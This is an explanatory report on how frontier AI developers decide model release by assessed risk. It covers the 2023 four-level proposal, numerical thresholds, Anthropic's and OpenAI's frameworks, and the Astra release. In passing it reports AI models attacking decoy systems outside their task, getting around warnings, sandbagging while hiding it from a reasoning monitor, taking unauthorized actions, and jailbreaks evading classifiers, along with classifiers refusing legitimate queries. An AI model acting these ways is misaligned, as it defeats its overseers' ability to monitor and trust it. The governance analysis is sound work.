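# Deciding the release of frontier AI models by assessed risk

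## The 2023 proposal: four levels of risk and four kinds of release

A frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains one on an enormous body of text and computer code, and the resulting model can draft letters, write software, summarise research papers and do many things nobody had in mind during training. The term includes models that may turn out to be harmless, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and customers sometimes find out first.

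Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer can offer it to the public in an app, sell access to other companies through a programming interface, give it to a few chosen customers, or keep it for its own staff (internal deployment). It can also release the model with open weights, which means publishing the numbers that were set in training and hold what the model has learned, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Risk assessment comes before this choice and involves estimating how likely the model is to contribute to some harm and how bad that harm would be. Much of it consists of capability tests, such as checking whether a person with no training in biology gets further towards a dangerous pathogen with the model than with an ordinary web search.

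In July 2023 a group of 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that a model's assessed risk should determine how it is released. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), made this one of four minimum standards for developers. A developer should assess a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. It should give outside experts enough access and time to check that assessment. It should follow a protocol that ties the form of release to the assessed risk, and it should keep monitoring the model once people are using it. The release protocol depends on the other three standards, because it relies on the assessment, any error the outside experts miss can affect the release decision, and monitoring can reopen that decision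 later. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough, and considered government licences for release among other means of enforcement.

### The mapping

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, calls this sort of rule a deployment decision protocol, meaning one that determines whether, how and under what conditions a developer makes a system available. Anderljung and colleagues offered their four-level rule as an example and expected others to adjust it.

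A model with no assessed severe risk needs no restrictions beyond those that other AI law imposes. Assessors can put a model in this category only if they judge severe harm "incredibly unlikely", assuming that people will improve the model after release. These post-deployment enhancements include fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), better prompts and added tools such as a search engine. The example system is a chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones. The limit is low, since GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months before the paper appeared, was already well above it.

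Assessors will often find no severe risk but remain unsure, perhaps because they suspect that a new fine-tuning method could draw out something their tests missed. The developer may then release the model but should keep its weights from high-risk parties and monitor carefully for signs that enhancements are making it more dangerous. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerges over perhaps 12 months, the model can move down to the unrestricted level, though the lack of evidence is reassuring only if the monitoring is good. The proposal's example is a personal assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature, including biology, as well as a person does, but has no new ideas of its own.

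Other models have some severe risks and some safe uses. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can help create new vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict the genotypes of pathogens that would escape the immunity vaccines give. For such a model, they list customer identity checks, limits on fine-tuning, bans on certain applications or release only for beneficial ones, and strict monitoring. They add that the developer should rigorously test whether these safeguards work.

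If nobody can mitigate the severe risks with "sufficiently high confidence", the developer should not release the model at all. It should protect the model from theft and consider deleting it. It should run any further experiments with great caution, in close consultation with independent safety experts, and perhaps only with a regulator's approval. The proposal's example is an assistant that can design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and can order their manufacture by itself.

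Whether a model gets a restricted release or no release therefore depends on residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. One model can qualify for restricted release while another with the same dangerous knowledge does not, because the first model's company has better filters.

### A model that changes level

A hypothetical history of the vaccine assistant shows how this would work over time. Before release, testers find that the model reads the immunology literature like a specialist but proposes nothing new, and they suspect that better tools might enable it to do so. This counts as notable uncertainty, so the developer sells access through its own interface, keeps the weights private and monitors the model.

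In the fifth month, an outside laboratory publishes a way to link the model to a program that predicts protein structures. The developer repeats its tests with the two linked and finds that the model can now propose promising vaccines and predict which viral variants would escape existing ones. The model moves up to the level for severe risks with safe uses, although its weights have not changed since release. The developer ends access to fine-tuning, limits the biology functions to vaccine researchers whose identity it has checked, and blocks predictions of immune escape for everyone else.

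In the eleventh month, testers find wording that gets past the block, and each repair lasts a few days. There is no longer any confidence in the safeguards, so under the mapping the developer has to withdraw the model. The paper's own example of an unreleasable system can order the manufacture of a pathogen. The assistant never gained that ability, but it reached the same risk level because its safeguards failed.

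Models can also move to a lower risk level. Anderljung and colleagues want assessors to take account of society's defences, so a vaccine that protected against whole families of viruses would make this model less risky even if the model itself didn't change.

The standard on monitoring triggers such moves. It includes a light version of the risk assessment, repeated about every three months and before any large update, along with channels for reporting incidents. When the level changes, the developer should change the safeguards promptly. It also needs the legal and technical ability to roll a model back at short notice. Suddenly withdrawing a model may endanger people who depend on a service built on it for their safety, so Anderljung and colleagues advise against such uses unless robust measures are in place to prevent that kind of failure.

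Everything the developer did in the invented case depended on running the model on its own computers. If it had published the weights at the start, anyone with a copy could have linked the model to the protein program in the fifth month, trained away its refusals and used it unobserved. The developer could still have revised its assessment, but it could not have recalled the copies from other people's machines. Theft has the same effect, which is why the no-release level includes security against theft. Cost makes the problem worse, because the most advanced models in 2023 took tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one.

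Anderljung and colleagues see value in open release. They call it potentially "an important public good" because it makes access cheaper and lets academic researchers study large models and hold developers to account. They compare limiting release to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it. Still, their mapping of risk levels to kinds of release leaves very little room for open weights. Under notable uncertainty, a developer must already keep weights from high-risk parties, and so cannot post them for download. That leaves open release only for models that assessors think would be safe even with substantial future enhancement.

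### Compared with what, and for what benefit

Two qualifications elsewhere in the paper change how the mapping works. The first is that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without it. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. This added risk is called marginal risk, and OpenAI had already used the idea in GPT-4's system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.

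Judging a model by the risk it adds to a baseline is sensible but hard to pin down. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that no one has settled on the baseline. It could be a world without AI, or one with every model now on the market, including the company's own. If companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each can justify behaving recklessly by saying the others will. Several companies have since written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies, so one company's lower standard lowers the standard for the rest. Koessler and colleagues also insist on absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

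Anderljung and colleagues make the other qualification in a footnote, writing that a decision to deploy should consider the benefits of a responsible release as well as the risk. The four levels don't account for these benefits, and only the provision for safe uses comes close to doing so. A model with severe risks that its safeguards can't contain stays unreleased, even if it might help to cure many diseases.

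Accounting for benefits properly would be hard. Caputo, Campos and colleagues note in *Risk Tiers*, a June 2025 memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, that a model's benefits tend to be diffuse and hard to predict, and that nobody has a good way to weigh growth in national income against expected deaths from a terrorist attack. They would focus on harm until the measurements improve. Shipping regulators once weighed benefit against risk by borrowing a benefit-to-risk ratio from aviation and estimating the benefit from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance is never captured as revenue.

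### The missing numbers

The mapping's main weakness is that it sets no numerical thresholds for its key terms, such as how many deaths make a risk "severe" or how much confidence in a safeguard is sufficient. Anderljung and colleagues concede that it is unclear where to draw the line for dangerous capabilities. Two careful teams could therefore assign the same model to different risk levels based on the same test results, and a team with a launch date could choose the more convenient level.

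Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI would have the same form. It might limit how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

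Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.10% a year, and assessors think a new model without safeguards would raise it to 0.15%. The added risk is 0.0005 × 10,000, or 5 expected deaths a year. If safeguards would stop four in five of the additional attacks, the residual risk is 1 expected death a year, and the company may release the model under a limit of 2. But the model would actually exceed that limit if the true increase were ten times the assessors' estimate, which would make the residual risk 10, or if the safeguards stopped only half of the additional attacks, which would make it 2.5.

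Caputo and colleagues would use calculations like this to define tiers, each covering a range of expected harm and carrying its own safeguards. To allow for error, they would add a buffer, which would be larger for less certain measurements and for higher tiers. In the invented case, a tenfold buffer would cut the working limit from 2 to 0.2, and the model would stay in the laboratory. They think cybersecurity suits the method best, because organisations already report attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Where estimates are too uncertain to use, they would define the tiers by scenarios instead, with the full harmful scenario marking the top tier and partial signs of it marking lower ones.

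Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about letting a risk estimate determine the decision. They recognize that fixing a limit in advance stops a company from later declaring whatever risk it faces acceptable, and lets it spend consistently across different dangers. But risk is hard to estimate because there is little data on AI incidents, the worst events are rare or unprecedented, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know the would-be attackers. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. One partial remedy is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total.

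For now, they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company would set a risk threshold, then use a model of how harm could occur to work out which capability would breach it. That capability becomes the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The company then decides mainly by capability tests, whose results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

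People would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable if the limits were numerical. Koessler and colleagues found that limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range, across industries and countries, from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. But a published limit would give outsiders something specific to dispute, which "sufficiently high confidence" hardly does. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limit, and Caputo and colleagues say that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society accepts, but in practice the companies have decided.

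### What companies adopted

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Twelve AI companies have since published safety frameworks, their policies for handling catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded all twelve.

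They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "may consider". They acknowledge that they graded documents rather than conduct and checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch anything. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, that of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates.

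Overall scores were low, from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. One criterion comes close to the 2023 standard. It asks whether a company has defined protocols for "go/no-go" decisions, with a clear account of how it makes key development and deployment decisions and on what basis. Here the companies did far better:

| Score on go/no-go protocols | Companies |
|---|---|
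| 75% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Cohere, xAI |

Most of these companies have adopted the idea of a protocol but not the numbers. All twelve scored 0% on stating a risk tolerance fully in figures, as severity times probability. None scored above 50% on committing to stop development or deployment when its safeguards fall short, and executives usually make the final decision.

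The capability thresholds that companies use instead also differ in what they trigger. Ziosi and colleagues found that crossing some thresholds rules out release or ends development, while crossing others requires progressively stronger safeguards. Many thresholds lack a safety margin to allow for weak tests or enhancements after release. These rules mostly concern release to outsiders. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and the public knows far less about how they decide to do that.

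## Anthropic: from fixed thresholds to written risk reports

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own release rule in September 2023, two months after the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. The rule is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic had published nine versions of it by July 2026.

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2, which required measures such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and its safeguards were much stricter. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.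 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sums up the promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

The 2023 mapping covers release, but Anthropic's promise also covered training. The promise concerned absolute risk, because Anthropic's models had to be acceptably safe whatever other companies did.

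Anthropic found its exact rules hard to follow. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. The policy had also called for a safety margin, so that a model that passed its tests would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic could not confidently predict that far with its methods. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

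### Claude Opus 4

The policy had its first real test in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. By then Anthropic was using capability thresholds. The relevant one was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, allowing for improvements that outsiders might make after release. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

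Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, though the company did not conclude that it had. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The trial was small, and a better plan on paper is still far from a working weapon. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision, and the company released the model under ASL-3 safeguards.

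Most users would have noticed little change. The main addition was what Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers, which Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes as additional AI systems that scan conversations for dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, wordings that get past the safeguards, and planned to train new classifiers on imitations of any it discovered. Anthropic concedes in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that the measures may occasionally affect legitimate queries. A biologist with an innocent question could therefore be refused, though Anthropic can exempt users it trusts.

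In this case the policy worked as its supporters had hoped, because uncertainty led Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards, at some cost to the company, when no law required them. But Anthropic had amended the standard eight days before the release. The earlier text did not require ASL-3 security to hold against insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and it may have been one, but it shows how easily a company that writes its own standard can change it just before having to meet it.

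The next threshold, a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, was harder to assess. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

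### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and had been revised four times by 8 July. The largest change was to what Anthropic promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

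The gap is widest for the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

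Anthropic recommends that, at that point, any developer should have to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), and publish the results for outside review.

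Anthropic now uses two kinds of document for much of what it once used fixed safeguards to do. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out non-binding goals on which Anthropic publicly grades itself. Risk Reports assess the overall danger from the company's models with their safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The decision therefore now includes benefits, which the 2023 mapping addressed only in a footnote, but Anthropic gives no formula for weighing them. Risk Reports come every three to six months rather than with each release, so a model can reach customers between reports. Anthropic has a procedure for updates on individual models in the meantime.

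The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead. If the argument for doing so rests largely on marginal risk, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These are real checks, but they all operate within a structure that Anthropic designed.

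Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. It will follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It will at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It will also delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic makes the initial judgment about whether these conditions hold, and much depends on that judgment.

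### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic defends the change as the answer to a collective action problem, because the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

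Critics answer that other people had relied on the old promise. Anthropic had encouraged them to by saying, in version 2.2 of its policy, that it hoped the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies and perhaps inform regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice Anthropic was known for. Someone who took a job there, or who argued against regulation because companies were binding themselves, can fairly complain that Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it threatened to become expensive.

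Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who had already said in February 2024 that voluntary governance works only until companies get close to human-level AI and competitive pressure takes over. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf says she thinks Anthropic always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and that it is now dropping a "veneer of safety".

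Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that the old promise had an exception. But that exception was much narrower than a general refusal to commit alone. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, and Anthropic had to say so publicly and make the case for regulation to the US government. By Anthropic's own account, that situation had not arisen.

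An invented example helps separate the two arguments. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.10% without advanced AI. Two companies have equally capable models with weak safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance is 0.50% if only one model is on the market and 0.52% if both are.

| Models on the market | Yearly chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10% |
| Either one | 0.50% |
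| Both | 0.52% |

Anthropic is right that a company withdrawing its model alone loses its customers and lowers the risk by only 0.02 percentage points. But this is true for both companies, and if both keep their models available for that reason, the public faces more than five times the original risk. Only a joint withdrawal removes the other 0.40 points, which is why an absolute limit makes most sense as a rule for everyone. Anthropic agrees, and says that third parties should probably decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. But it no longer offers to keep to the limit before such a system exists.

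The example also assumes that one model can substitute for the other, which is roughly true of misuse but much less true of a model that might sabotage its own developer. A rival's unsafe model doesn't reduce that danger, so the marginal risk is close to the absolute risk. This is also the case when a company's model is well ahead of the rest, because no comparable model is on the market.

### Claude Mythos Preview

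Anthropic was in a similar position in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided against general release. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A criminal with the same tool could have attacked systems before anyone repaired them.

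So Anthropic first gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. This is a simple form of staged release, and it resembles how the 2023 proposal treats models with severe risks and some safe uses.

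Anthropic said at the time that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The policy had never attached fixed safeguards to hacking ability. Version 2.2 listed it among the abilities to keep investigating and mentioned phased deployment as something to consider. Managers therefore chose the company's most cautious release to that point without its written thresholds requiring it. That reflects well on them, but it also means the thresholds did not cover the danger that turned out to be most pressing.

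### METR's review of the risk report

The new policy depends heavily on the quality of the Risk Reports. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic builds its case on misalignment from eight main claims. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. The next claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Later claims cover what monitoring and other safeguards would catch if those judgements were wrong. Anthropic also lists ways the case could fail. For example, its models may be better at hiding things than it believes, or they may recognise tests more often than it believes and behave well only then.

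METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

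Reassurance based on limited capability does not last long when capability is growing quickly. METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. This suggests that Anthropic's threshold for automated research is no longer remote, but does not establish that the company has crossed it, because the threshold uses a broader measure of progress and a different baseline.

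METR's review still counts in favour of the new system. Under the old policy, the public mostly learned whether a model was above or below a threshold. A long written argument gives outsiders reasoning they can examine and criticise, and METR did so with access to material the public could not see. But its criticism did not oblige Anthropic to hold back any release.

### The pause of November 2026

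On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the essay in which he described several delays. The delays concern different models and different stages of development, though news reports conflated them.

Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches for customers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause lasts until the classifiers improve, and Amodei gave no end date. The six-week delay in the headline applies to the next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Anthropic postponed it from November to January, and may postpone it further, to better protect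 the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model, delaying full internal deployment while testing continued and the company strengthened its monitoring and controls. Few developers had said publicly that they were holding a model back from their own employees, who are usually the first to use it.

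Anthropic's management appears to have chosen all this freely. Amodei describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", unlike the withdrawals that the US government had forced on it in June. The written policy requires only that misuse classifiers be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic introduced. In November, the classifiers failed a higher standard that the company had set for its more capable models. The commitment to delay when leading the race also seems not to have applied, since Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Since April, the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit.

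The company had paused work before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that by November the company was moving more than 100 other employees from the teams that build its models. Anthropic had also become better at finding its own weak points. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for attacking its classifiers, designed to match everything that hundreds of outside bounty hunters could find. That may be part of why the classifiers looked inadequate a few weeks later, though this is a guess.

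These events weaken the argument that no company can afford to slow down alone. Anthropic did so, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is far shorter than the pause the 2023 promise might have required. Amodei still considers a full halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

Critics doubt that the delays add much safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He expects more from another step in the essay, a trial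 rule requiring Anthropic to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next ones. He estimates that following this rule throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

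## OpenAI's Astra models: one released, one cancelled, one released later

OpenAI had slowed work on its strongest model, Astra, three months before Anthropic's pause of November 2026. At the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. Within eight weeks of the first warning about Astra, OpenAI had released one version and cancelled the next. OpenAI also had a written threshold for hacking ability, which Anthropic lacked when it held back Claude Mythos Preview.

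### The Preparedness Framework

That threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 proposal gave no number for "severe". But OpenAI gives no probability, so it is still unclear how small the chance of such harm has to be.

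Each kind of ability has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

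OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and must protect the model from theft during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model acting on its own before using it internally on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards throughout development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet defined those safeguards. The rule was to halt further development of any Critical model until it had, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

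OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the grade was medium or below, and could keep developing one only if the grade was high or below. In the 2025 version, the grade describes what the model can do, regardless of safeguards. For example, OpenAI might have graded a model medium and released it under the old version if the model could automate serious cyberattacks but had filters that stopped nearly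 all of them. Under the 2025 version, the same model is High, and OpenAI may release it if the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership are satisfied with the filters.

The newer grades are more informative, because they show outsiders how much harm a model could do if the filters failed or a thief copied the weights. But under the old version, OpenAI would have had to state publicly that the remaining risk was only medium before releasing a very dangerous model. Now it can release a model it openly calls Critical, as long as it considers the safeguards sufficient.

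OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The condition about overall risk tests marginal risk, so it is easy to meet when a dangerous model is already on the market. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is stricter. If every company followed it, none could drop below another's safeguards, but all of them could still weaken theirs towards the level of a company that had no such rule.

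In the ordinary process, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges safeguards. For Astra, however, OpenAI based its argument on the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on the clause about rivals.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

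On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so, and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development is debatable. Smaller-scale work continued under the stricter controls, and on 28 August the company restarted a large run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for future versions of Astra. OpenAI can argue that it had only a suspicion in early August and had set new requirements by the time it was sure. But the April 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare those requirements with. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future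 work, although the company had expected to make them before a model reached this point.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the strongest evidence for the Critical grade, which came from trials by the company's own security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and of an operating system, but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

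Standard tests were less informative. Astra got a perfect score on a public set of known flaws, but it may have remembered some of them from training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

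Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved far more of Irregular's challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol had, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest problems. Someone with only these results might have graded the model High. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter grade, which delayed its own product.

The system card compares the two models on many other tests. The selection below covers hacking ability, behaviour and how easily OpenAI can monitor the models.

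| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges in real software and hardware solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Targets broken into, in a test inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreak attempts for help with cyberattacks refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Runs in which the model attacked decoy systems outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Runs in which the model tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
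| Deliberate underperformance noticed by a monitor reading the model's reasoning, when the model had instructions to hide it | nearly 100% | under 11% |

Astra was less dangerous in biology, where OpenAI graded it High, and it stayed below the High threshold for speeding up AI research.

### What OpenAI held back

Most customers received Astra without its most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI reserved those for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders often need to write a working attack to check how serious a flaw is, but criminals can use the same attack. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks with standard access. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92% of them, but only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests.

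OpenAI also staged the release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days. All this is close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed for a model with severe risks and some safe uses.

OpenAI's argument that the remaining risk was acceptable covers two dangers, criminals who misuse Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

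OpenAI uses several layers of defence against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts. Four outside companies tried to break these defences and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find some, which the company says it has since addressed.

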